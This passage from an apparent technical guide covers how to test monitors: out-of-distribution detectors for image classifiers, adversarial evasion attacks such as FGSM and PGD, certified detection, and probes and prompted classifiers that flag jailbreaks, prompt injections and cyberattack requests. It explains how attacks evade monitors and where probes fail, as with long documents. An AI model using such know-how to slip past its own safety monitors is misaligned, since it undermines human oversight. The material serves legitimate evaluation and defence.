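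Some of the contamination came from similar class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other familiar objects were there by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, even found the same photograph of an igloo in both Places and ImageNet.

Contamination adds noise and also lowers the scores of monitors that work well. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 supposedly unfamiliar images in a test set contain familiar objects. Monitor A relies on a strong classifier that recognises small or half-hidden objects, so it passes 95% of those 600 images. It also flags 90% of the other 400. Monitor B relies on a weaker classifier that misses many background objects, so it passes half of the 600 and flags 70% of the 400.

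| Monitor | Flags among 600 familiar | Flags among 400 unfamiliar | True miss rate | Miss rate if all 1,000 count as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 360 | 10% | 61% |
| B | 300 | 280 | 30% | 42% |
| Perfect | 0 | 400 | 0% | 60% |

Monitor B appears to be the best of the three, although it misses three times as many unfamiliar images as A and raises ten times as many false alarms. Bitterwolf and colleagues show real cases of this kind of misleading result. In a picture of an empty desert road, a strong classifier confidently recognised a pole at the roadside, so a confidence check accepted the image as familiar and the test recorded a miss. A weaker classifier didn't recognise the pole and was uncertain, which the test counted as a correct detection.

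In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 11 older sets with EVA02-L, a strong classifier. With the best of 21 monitors for each set, the average miss rate was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. On Species, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, so picking the best monitor for each makes their miss rates slightly optimistic.

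### NINCO and its unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult set requires checking the images by hand. Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They first compared each candidate class with dictionary definitions and biological classifications. They then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 familiar classes. They removed all ambiguous images and any in which a familiar object was even partly visible.

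They recommend publishing the result for every class, because the average hides large differences. One of the strongest monitors missed 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of those of doughnuts, which resemble its bagels. The 64 classes are not a random sample of the inputs a system might receive, so the average isn't an estimate of the miss rate in production.

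The strict rule about familiar objects excludes scenes that contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. A car's camera often records such scenes, for example a known road sign beside an unknown one. Testers who care about them need a separate test set with a label for each object.

NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images of one kind, such as all-black pictures. A covered lens or a broken camera could produce such images, and any good monitor should flag them. Under the suggested rule, a monitor fails a unit test if it misses more than 10% of the images. The tester then reports the number of failed tests rather than the average miss rate, because missing every black image would raise an average over 17 tests by only about six percentage points.

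Some otherwise strong monitors fail unit tests badly. The Mahalanobis monitor measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. When Bitterwolf and colleagues combined it with a classifier called ConvNeXt, it did well on NINCO but missed every black, white and grey image. A plain confidence check on the same classifier caught them all, and so did the Mahalanobis monitor with a different classifier. The tester therefore has to run the unit tests on the exact combination of monitor and classifier that will be used.

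### Mislabelled images as a harder test

By 2026, NINCO had become fairly easy for the best combinations of model and monitor. With EVA02-L and the best of 21 monitors, the miss rate was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set by Rozumnyi and colleagues.

The Fi-ImageNet-1k test set comes from labeling mistakes in ImageNet itself. One picture was labeled "electric ray" but showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish that isn't among the 1,000 classes. Such images come from the same sources as the familiar ones, so a monitor can't spot them by picture quality. They are also difficult, since they had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels.

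An earlier project had failed to assign 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to any class. Two annotators independently reviewed each of these images, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and the most similar familiar classes. A third joined them when they disagreed. They accepted 655 images as unfamiliar, found familiar objects in 962 and set aside 980 as ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that the earlier project had explicitly marked as belonging to no class, they found a familiar object in 42%. One round of human checking is evidently not enough for images this close to the familiar classes.

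The 65.0% figure describes performance on very hard cases, since more than half of the images show close relatives of a familiar class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. ImageNet's training images may contain similar labelling mistakes, in which case the classifier could have learned to label some barbs as electric rays.

Models that process both pictures and text did better when the monitor also had a list of names for things outside the 1,000 classes. The monitor flags an image that matches those names better than the familiar ones. The lowest miss rate was about 51% with names suggested by a language model and 6% with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. No deployed monitor would have the correct names, but the result suggests that the models can distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones and that the monitors lack the right names to compare the images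 with.

### Images chosen to fool one model

A quick way to make a hard test is to keep only the images that fool an existing model. This is fine for finding that model's weaknesses but unfair when comparing it with others. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 of 100 images, and their misses are independent. If the tester keeps only the 20 images that the first monitor misses, that monitor's miss rate becomes 100%, while the second should miss about four of them, or 20%.

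ImageNet-O is biased against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, because the dataset's makers selected unfamiliar images to which ResNet-50 gave confident answers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, compared 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O, using each classifier's confidence as the monitor's score. ResNet-50 came last, behind even small networks designed for phones.

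A poor score on such a set can still reflect a real weakness. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best monitor for ResNet-50 missed 69.2% of ImageNet-O images, compared with 18.0% for EVA02-L. The gap was nearly as wide on NINCO, at 59.4% and 16.9%, so EVA02-L being a better model probably explains most of the ImageNet-O gap. Using the best of 21 monitors may also have reduced the bias, because the images in ImageNet-O were selected to defeat plain confidence.

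Galil and colleagues propose making a separate test for each model. They calculate the model's average confidence on 150 images from each unfamiliar class and use it to sort the classes from easiest to hardest. They then choose groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty and test the model on 50 other images from each class. Most classes appeared at every level for at least one model, so no single list of hard classes exists. The method makes the selection equally unfavourable to every model, but it doesn't guarantee that the images are free of familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such objects in 38.2% of the images they sampled, even though Galil and colleagues had removed overlapping class names.

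### Rankings that change with the domain

The best monitor on one collection of images can be among the worst on another. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven monitors on 17 collections, using the same image-and-text model throughout. Every monitor missed more than 80% of the unfamiliar images on at least one collection. The table shows three of the monitors. NegLabel compares an image with a list of outside names, and MaxLogit measures how strongly the image matches its best familiar class.

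| Familiar images | Mahalanobis misses | NegLabel misses | MaxLogit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 96% | 47% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0% | 38% | 61% |

NegLabel performed best of the seven monitors on ImageNet-1k and worst on CIFAR-100. It takes names for things outside the familiar classes from a dictionary, and it selected nearly the same names for other datasets as for ImageNet, where they happen to suit the test images. The Mahalanobis monitor works best when the familiar images form compact groups, as satellite images do.

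The satellite result is weaker evidence than it looks, because its unfamiliar images were mostly everyday photographs. For many of the collections, de la Jara and colleagues also allowed familiar classes to appear among the unfamiliar images. The reversal between ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-100 is stronger evidence, since both used standard test sets. Two of the five ImageNet sets are contaminated, but far too little to explain the 49-point gap between the Mahalanobis monitor and NegLabel.

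*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image models and finds that a monitor's performance depends on both how the model was trained and which unfamiliar images are used. *MOOD* (2026) tests monitors on models that predict the properties of materials, and no monitor reached an average AUROC above 0.55. A monitor's high rank on photographs is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another kind of model.

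Tuning can also produce a ranking of monitors that doesn't hold on other datasets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a monitor for CIFAR-100 classifiers using examples of unfamiliar images. It reached an AUROC of 0.945 on other images from the same unfamiliar dataset, but only 0.747 on a dataset it had not seen. A simple score with no tuning reached 0.808. The fitted monitor had mostly learned to recognise the dataset it was fitted on. Lee and Kang report that choosing a single setting on a separate dataset did not cause this problem.

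### Steps for building and auditing a set

1. List unfamiliar things that the system could plausibly meet, and sort them by their similarity to the known classes.
2. Collect them with the system's own sensors if possible. When borrowing images, take some familiar objects from the same source too. If the monitor flags Belgian stop signs as often as signs found only in Belgium, it is probably reacting to the source.
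3. Remove withheld classes from the training data of both the model and the monitor, then retrain both.
4. Compare the class lists for synonyms, broader and narrower terms, and objects that usually appear together, such as pool balls and pool tables.
5. Have two people inspect every image, with the most similar familiar classes on display. Ask a third to help settle disagreements, and set aside anything still ambiguous.
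6. Search for copies of training images, then run the leak and overlap checks on any withheld classes.
7. Add black, white and grey images and other simple signs of sensor failure, and report these results separately.
8. Use different unfamiliar datasets for tuning and for the final test.
9. Report the miss rate for each class at a stated false-alarm rate, and repeat the comparison between monitors whenever the model or the kind of input changes.

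## Generating adversarial inputs

To test how a monitor would cope with an attacker, the tester has to compute inputs that cause failures, because collected photographs, even hard ones, were not designed to defeat it. The methods in this section suit images and other numerical inputs. Adversarial text prompts need different methods.

### Specifying the attacker

A detection rate against attacks means little unless the tester states what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) specifies these for several systems, including a traffic-sign classifier. The attacker knows every detail of the classifier, starts from an image it classifies correctly, and tries to make it misclassify the image. The defender states a limit ε on the size of the change and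 guarantees nothing about larger changes.

Attackers may know less about the monitor than about the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes three levels of knowledge: the attacker doesn't know about the monitor, knows how it works but not its exact settings, or knows everything. Testers should always include an attacker who knows everything, because testers have full access anyway and a monitor that is safe only while its settings stay secret is fragile.

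Testers usually measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 8/255, a common L∞ limit, gives an L2 size of 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.1 is far stricter. If the change is spread evenly, each value can change by only 0.0018, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, although an attacker could also concentrate the change in a few pixels.

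The attacker may want to prevent an alarm or to cause one. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, write both goals as formulas for a monitor of unfamiliar inputs. If *s*(*x*) is the monitor's score for an input *x*, with high scores suspicious, and δ is a change no larger than ε, the goals are:

- To hide an unfamiliar input, make *s*(*x* + δ) as small as possible.
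- To cause a false alarm on a familiar input, make *s*(*x* + δ) as large as possible.

Frequent false alarms can stop a car repeatedly or lead its operator to switch the monitor off. Stoica and colleagues found that some monitors, including ODIN, resist one of these attacks but not the other, so a tester should run both.

An attack on a monitor that detects model errors succeeds when the model gets an input wrong and the monitor raises no alarm. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) uses this definition and also requires that the model classified the original input correctly.

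### Computing the change

The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, needs only one step. Let *J*(*x*, *y*) be the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct answer *y* a low probability. The gradient ∇*J* shows, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss rises as that value rises. The altered image is

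*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*)).

The gradient's sign is +1 or −1 wherever the gradient isn't zero, so each input value there moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.03, a value of 0.50 with a negative gradient becomes 0.47. A value of 0.99 with a positive gradient would become 1.02, so the tester sets it back to 1.

One network in the 2014 paper misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A monitor that flags low confidence would probably have missed most of those errors.

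A single large step can overshoot. Suppose changing one pixel by *d* raises the score of a wrong class by *d* − 15*d*², and the classifier's answer changes once the rise reaches 0.01. A step of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.05 and fails, while a step of 0.025 raises it by about 0.016 and succeeds. Real networks also curve like this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that their outputs were much less linear along the fast gradient sign direction than along random directions.

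Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps:

1. Start from the original image or from a random image within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring the image back within the limit and the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then start again from another random image.

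As a formula, each step is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*))),

where Π stands for step 4. Under an L∞ limit, Π moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value. Under an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole change in proportion until its size is ε. Zhang and colleagues used 40 steps and 10 restarts.

The choice of attack method can determine whether a monitor appears to work. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested a monitor called SCALE on small photographs. SCALE's AUROC was 0.775 against the fast gradient sign method but 0.345 against PGD, which is worse than guessing.

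### Why random noise is no substitute

Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1.

The worst change raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every other feature by 0.1. Each of the 1,000 features then adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the output, for a total of 1.0. If the tester instead picks the direction of each change at random, most effects cancel, and the typical total is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

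| Features | Worst change in output | Typical random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

The ratio is the square root of the number of features, so the gap is wider for larger images. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets out the argument behind this example, which is that a tiny change to each feature can add up to a large change in the output if there are enough features.

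Suppose the output is a monitor's score, which must fall by 0.5 to avoid an alarm. The attacker can do this with half of the allowed change, but random changes would succeed less than once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A tester could therefore inject noise for years and report a perfect detection rate. Larger noise doesn't solve the problem, because a typical random change would reach 1.0 only if the tester changed each feature by about 3.2, far beyond the limit. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 would have no effect if half the weights were negative.

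Real networks aren't linear, so the ratio for a deployed model will differ. Noise injection is still the right test for a failing sensor, because the sensor's errors don't depend on the model's weights.

### Keeping only the valid cases

An attack program always returns an image, but the image isn't always a fair test. For a monitor of model errors, the tester should check three things:

1. The change is within the limit. The tester should measure it on the final file, because saving an image rounds its values and can enlarge the change or erase it.
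2. The true label is the same. People should judge this, as with other altered inputs.
3. The model was right on the original image and is wrong on the altered one.

The second check can fail for every image if the limit is too large. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) describes a detector that its developers tested on handwritten digits with an L2 limit of 8.9. This limit exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a real handwritten 8.

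The third check depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a false alarm, the model's output should still be correct. If the attacker wants to hide an unfamiliar object, people should confirm that the object is still unfamiliar.

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 photographs that the classifier reads correctly.

| Result of the attack | Photographs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Change over the limit | 20 | 20 |
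| True label changed or unclear | 30 | 25 |
| Classifier still right | 550 | 495 |
| Valid case | 400 | 300 |

The monitor flagged 84% of the altered photographs, but its detection rate is 75%, the share of valid cases it flagged. The 495 alarms on photographs that the classifier still read correctly count as false alarms. The tester should repeat the attack on the 50 photographs that failed the first two checks, since a real attacker would try again.

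The tester should also report how often the attack both fooled the classifier and got past the monitor, here 100 times in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues calculate this rate by multiplying the share of attacks that fool the classifier (40%) by the monitor's miss rate (25%), which gives 10%. A classifier that was harder to fool would lower the rate even if the monitor stayed the same.

### Why the measured rate is an upper bound

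A monitor is safe on a photograph only if it flags every allowed change to it that makes the model err. Testers can't try every such change, so the monitor may flag all the ones they try and still miss another. The measured detection rate is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case rate.

Suppose three attacks each make the classifier misread the same 100 photographs. The monitor misses photographs 1 to 10 under the first attack, 6 to 20 under the second and 18 to 22 under the third. Its detection rates are 90%, 85% and 95%, which average 90%. But an attacker who can choose the best attack for each photograph gets past the monitor on 22 of them. The worst-case detection rate is therefore at most 78%, since adding a fourth attack could lower it but not raise it. To measure this rate, the tester should count a photograph as missed if the monitor misses it under any attack, rather than average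 the results of the attacks. How well the 78% applies to other photographs is a separate question, which depends on the sample size.

For attacks that aim to cause false alarms, the measured false-alarm rate is a lower bound on the worst case, because a stronger attack might cause more.

An attack that ignores the monitor usually gives a very loose bound, because it searches only for model errors, and any error it finds gets past the monitor only by luck. Tramèr and *GraphRectify* (2026) both point out that detectors that looked strong against such attacks have often failed against attacks that took them into account.

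An attack can be new to a detector without being designed to evade it, so testing on new types of attack doesn't necessarily show how well the detector resists evasion. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its detector's threshold on clean images, aiming for a 2% false-alarm rate, and includes tests on attacks that the developers did not use to build it.

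### Tramèr's theorem as a check on bold claims

A test gives only an upper bound, so it helps to be able to recognise implausibly good results. Tramèr's theorem offers a way to do this by converting a claim about detection into one about classification, where researchers know much more about what is achievable.

The theorem treats the classifier and its monitor as one system. The system is robust on a photograph at distance ε if it reads the clean photograph correctly without an alarm, and either raises an alarm or answers correctly on every image within ε. Given such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust at distance ε/2:

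1. Run the system on the received image. If there is no alarm, return its answer.
2. If there is an alarm, search the images within ε/2 of the received one for an image that causes no alarm, and return the system's answer for that image.

If an attacker has changed the photograph by at most ε/2, the clean version is within the search area and causes no alarm, so the search always finds an unflagged image. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean photograph, and the system answers correctly on every unflagged image within that distance.

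In a one-dimensional example, a clean 30 sign sits at 0 and ε is 2. The system reads 30 at distances up to 0.5 from 0, raises an alarm at distances from 0.5 to 2, and reads 80 beyond that. An attacker moves the sign to 0.9, which causes an alarm. The search covers −0.1 to 1.9, where the only images that cause no alarm lie between −0.1 and 0.5, and the system reads all of them as 30.

The new classifier is far too slow for practical use because its search has to cover every combination of an image's thousands of values, but it is useful as an argument. It needs no more training data than the original system, and Tramèr knows of no way to make classifiers more robust just by giving them more computing time. This is reason to doubt any claim that implies a slow classifier could be far better than any existing one.

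To apply the check, the tester subtracts the monitor's miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This gives a cautious estimate of the robust accuracy claimed, which the tester compares with that of the best known classifier at half the distance. One detector for small photographs had a miss rate of 19% and a false-alarm rate of 20% at an L2 distance of 4, and its classifier was wrong 5% of the time, which leaves 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at a distance of 2 reached 10%. For another detector, the claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier at 1.45 reached 30%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best of the time.

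A failed check doesn't prove the claim wrong, since the developers might have made a breakthrough. A detector that flags every attack can still pass the check if it raises many false alarms. One of Zhang and colleagues' detectors flagged every successful attack on small photographs at an L2 limit of 0.1, but it also flagged 29.5% of the clean images. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.5%, and the theorem implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at the tiny distance of 0.05.

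*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that a detector raised the robust accuracy of one classifier from 55.9% to 83.1%, and that of a much weaker one from 6.8% to 77.4%. How surprising these gains are depends on the perturbation limit and on whether false alarms on clean images count against the system. For small photographs, 83.1% at an L∞ limit of 8/255 would imply the same accuracy at 4/255, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%, so the improvement would be believable. At 20/255, the comparison would be with 59%, and a tester should look for a stronger attack before believing the result.

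The theorem applies only to attacks measured by a distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for stickers, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, doesn't have this property.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) confirm that the theorem holds for limited changes if computing time doesn't matter. It doesn't carry over to the setting they study, where attackers may submit any input and both sides have limited computing power. They prove that every learnable classification task in that setting has either an attack that beats all defenders whose computing power is at most about the square root of the attacker's, or a defence that withstands all attackers whose computing power is at most about the square root of the defender's. They also construct a task with many valid answers per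 question, on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that would beat any fixed model. A claim about such a defence needs different evidence from the half-distance check.

### Certified detection and its cost

A certificate is a calculation that covers every allowed change, including those no attack has found. For an unfamiliar image, it gives the highest confidence the classifier could have after any allowed change. If that confidence is still low enough to cause an alarm, no allowed change can hide the image.

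Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, calculate this with interval bounds. They replace each pixel value *x* with the range from *x* − ε to *x* + ε and calculate the resulting ranges at every layer of the network. For example, if *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*a* − 3*b* is between −0.1 and 0.9. The ranges always contain the true values, but in a deep network they can become too wide to be useful.

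Meinke and colleagues avoid that problem by certifying only a small second network, which estimates the probability *g* that an image is familiar. They combine it with an ordinary classifier so that the final confidence in any of the *K* classes can't exceed *g* + (1 − *g*)/*K*. If there are ten classes and *g* is certified to stay below 0.2, the confidence stays below 0.28 whatever the ordinary classifier outputs.

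One experiment used classifiers trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The attacker could change each pixel value of a house-number image by up to 0.01.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, guaranteed | AUROC, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0 | 0.003 |
| With certified network | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.533 | 0.541 |

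The certified version's true worst case lies between the guaranteed figure, 0.533, and the figure under attack, 0.541, so even a perfect attack could do little more damage. The ordinary classifier has no guarantee, and the attack defeated it almost completely.

The certified version kept its accuracy, but its guarantee is weak. In the worst case, a familiar photograph gets higher confidence than an attacked house number only slightly more than half the time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, no method at the time, including this one, could guarantee a useful miss rate. The method also needs a suitable collection of unfamiliar images for training and doesn't cover attacks on familiar images.

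Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) averages the classifier's confidence over many noisy copies of an image. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, a change of L2 size *d* can raise the average by at most about 0.8*d*/σ. With σ = 0.25 and an average confidence of 0.60, no change of size 0.05 can raise the average above 0.76. The guarantee applies to the average, not to the original classifier's confidence. It also holds only with high probability, because the tester has to estimate the average from a sample of noisy copies.

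Zhang and colleagues certify the detection of adversarial inputs instead of unfamiliar ones. Their method uses the margin, the gap between the classifier's two highest scores, and a constant *L* that limits how fast the scores can change with the image. If a change of L2 size ε changes the classifier's answer, the margin on the changed image is at most √2 × *L* × ε. A monitor that flags every image with a margin that small therefore catches every successful attack of that size or smaller. It also flags every clean image with a small margin, as their results for a network with *L* = 1 show.

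| L2 limit ε | Guaranteed detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

Only specially designed networks have a known and useful value of *L*, and the design usually reduces their accuracy. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate *L* near each image, so the full guarantee no longer holds. They report that 76% of the successful attacks on one such network were both detected and certified at a limit of 0.1. But they could calculate this figure only afterwards, using the clean originals and a finite set of attacks, so a deployed monitor couldn't identify which of its inputs the certificate covered.

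These detectors are also slow. On an older graphics processor, the fastest took 0.19 seconds per full-size photograph, and randomised smoothing took 3.76 seconds. Zhang and colleagues say that a car's vision system has only tens of milliseconds.

These drawbacks help explain why some of the newest work offers less than a full certificate. Stoica and colleagues' 2026 monitor also uses noisy copies. They report an AUROC up to 0.40 higher than earlier methods under attack, but they tested only particular attacks, so the result is another upper bound on robustness. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a less demanding check that limits how often the system accepts a non-robust input, averaged over future data. This suits ordinary use better than deliberate attack, because an attacker can keep sending inputs on which the check fails.

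Even a full certificate covers only changes within its limit. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. For example, suppose a sticker on a road sign covers 25 pixels of a small colour photograph and changes each of their 75 values by 0.5. The L2 size of the change is 4.3, more than four times the largest limit in the table above. At that limit, the monitor already flagged 95% of clean images.

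## Testing monitors of language models

Limits on how far an adversarial image may differ from the original have no good counterpart in text, where one added word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Testers of language-model monitors therefore mainly use labelled prompts, conversations and replies. The results depend heavily on where these examples come from and what their labels mean.

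### Three kinds of monitor

A text classifier labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. Many current classifiers are guardrail models, which are language models that developers have trained further for this task. A prompted language model does the same task without special training by following written instructions supplied with the text.

An activation probe doesn't read the text itself. It is a small classifier that uses the activations the monitored model computes anyway while processing the text. The model produces a list of numbers *x*ⱼ for each of the *n* tokens (words or pieces of words). The simplest probe multiplies each list by learned weights *w* and averages the results:

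score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model. A probe can also decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

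The instructions given to a prompted model are part of the monitor. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested one language model with four versions of its instructions for spotting prompt injections, which are commands hidden in data, such as emails, that an AI agent reads. With one version, the model detected 11% of the injections and had a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. With another, it detected 93% and had a false-alarm rate of 18.9%. Testers should settle the wording of the instructions before the test and repeat the test if the wording changes.

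### What goes into the test set

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier Google model, for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because attackers, students and security staff ask similar questions. Their examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones include a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax happened.

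For each of the nine test sets, the table shows whether the same kind of input also appeared in the training data, which determined the probe's weights, and in the validation data, which determined its threshold. The last column shows how heavily an error on each set counts.

| Test set | In training? | In validation? | Error weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Long ordinary prompts | No | No | 50 |
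| Short look-alikes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Multi-turn look-alikes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | 5 |
| Long attacks | No | No | 5 |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | 5 |
| Rewritten attacks | No | No | 5 |

Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. As with adversarial images, a monitor's detection rate on any fixed set of jailbreaks is only an upper bound on its worst-case detection rate.

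No prompt appears in more than one split. The real user prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. All the ordinary prompts in the test set were about coding, and none of those in the validation set were. The test therefore checks whether a threshold chosen on general prompts still works on coding prompts, which a random split of one collection could not do.

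Making long versions of short prompts can easily break this separation. Of 2,147 long attacks, the researchers removed 1,711 because they contained a request that was also in the short training data. A search for identical prompts would have missed these, because the added text made each long prompt different from the short one.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the error rates. If *e*ᵢ is the error rate on set *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight, the loss is

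Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

False alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight because attacks are rare, and false alarms on look-alikes have the smallest because Kramár and colleagues consider an occasional alarm on a security question acceptable.

The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the loss there is (50*f* + 5*m*)/55, where *f* is the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate. Suppose a probe has three possible thresholds:

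| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2% | 14% | 1.45% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 9% | 1.36% |
| Low | 1.5% | 6% | 1.91% |

The medium threshold is the best choice. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while each extra percentage point of false alarms prevents more than ten points of misses. The weight of 2 does not affect this choice because the validation data has no look-alikes. It affects only the overall test score.

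Choosing the weights takes judgement. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they eventually selected, this change cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. They published both sets of results. Teams should fix their weights before seeing any results if they can, because otherwise it is easy to choose weights that favour a preferred monitor.

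The paper's overall scores are best read as a rough ranking, because applying its stated weights to the nine published error rates gives 7.3% for a plain attention probe instead of the listed 3.53%. The individual error rates are more informative, since another team can apply its own weights to them.

### Long documents

The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. Kramár and colleagues added code to both ordinary and harmful requests, so a monitor could not identify the attacks by length alone.

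| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, long ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-token probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Sliding-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 150, while every ordinary token has a value of −1 and a weight of 1. With 50 ordinary tokens around the request, the average is 0.99. With 900,000, it is −0.98, because the ordinary tokens' combined weight is much greater than the request's. A monitor with a threshold of 0 would therefore catch the request in the short text but miss it in the long one.

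The highest-token probe avoids this by using the highest values instead of the average. It has 20 parts, called heads, that each value the tokens differently, and it adds up the highest value from each head. Extra code can't dilute these maximums, but it makes a misleading token more likely. If one ordinary token in a million got a high value by accident, a prompt of 500 tokens would contain such a token about 0.05% of the time, and a document of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

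The threshold could not correct for this, because the validation data had no long documents. The 82.1% figure is also unstable, since probes of this type varied a lot between training runs. With the earlier error weights, the same design raised false alarms on 23.4% of long ordinary prompts, which would still be far too many for a deployed service.

Kramár and colleagues selected the sliding-window probe, which averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a harmful sentence still stands out. An ordinary attention probe trained on long documents worked about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks and raising false alarms on 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, but training it took 22 times the computing resources.

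A test with only short prompts would have found little difference between these monitors. Testers should include documents of the maximum length the system accepts, each in a harmful and a harmless version.

### Conversations with many turns

In some conversations, no single message is clearly harmful but the whole exchange is. The tester therefore has to label the conversation as a whole and record the turn at which the harm becomes clear. The look-alikes should develop in a similar way without ever becoming harmful.

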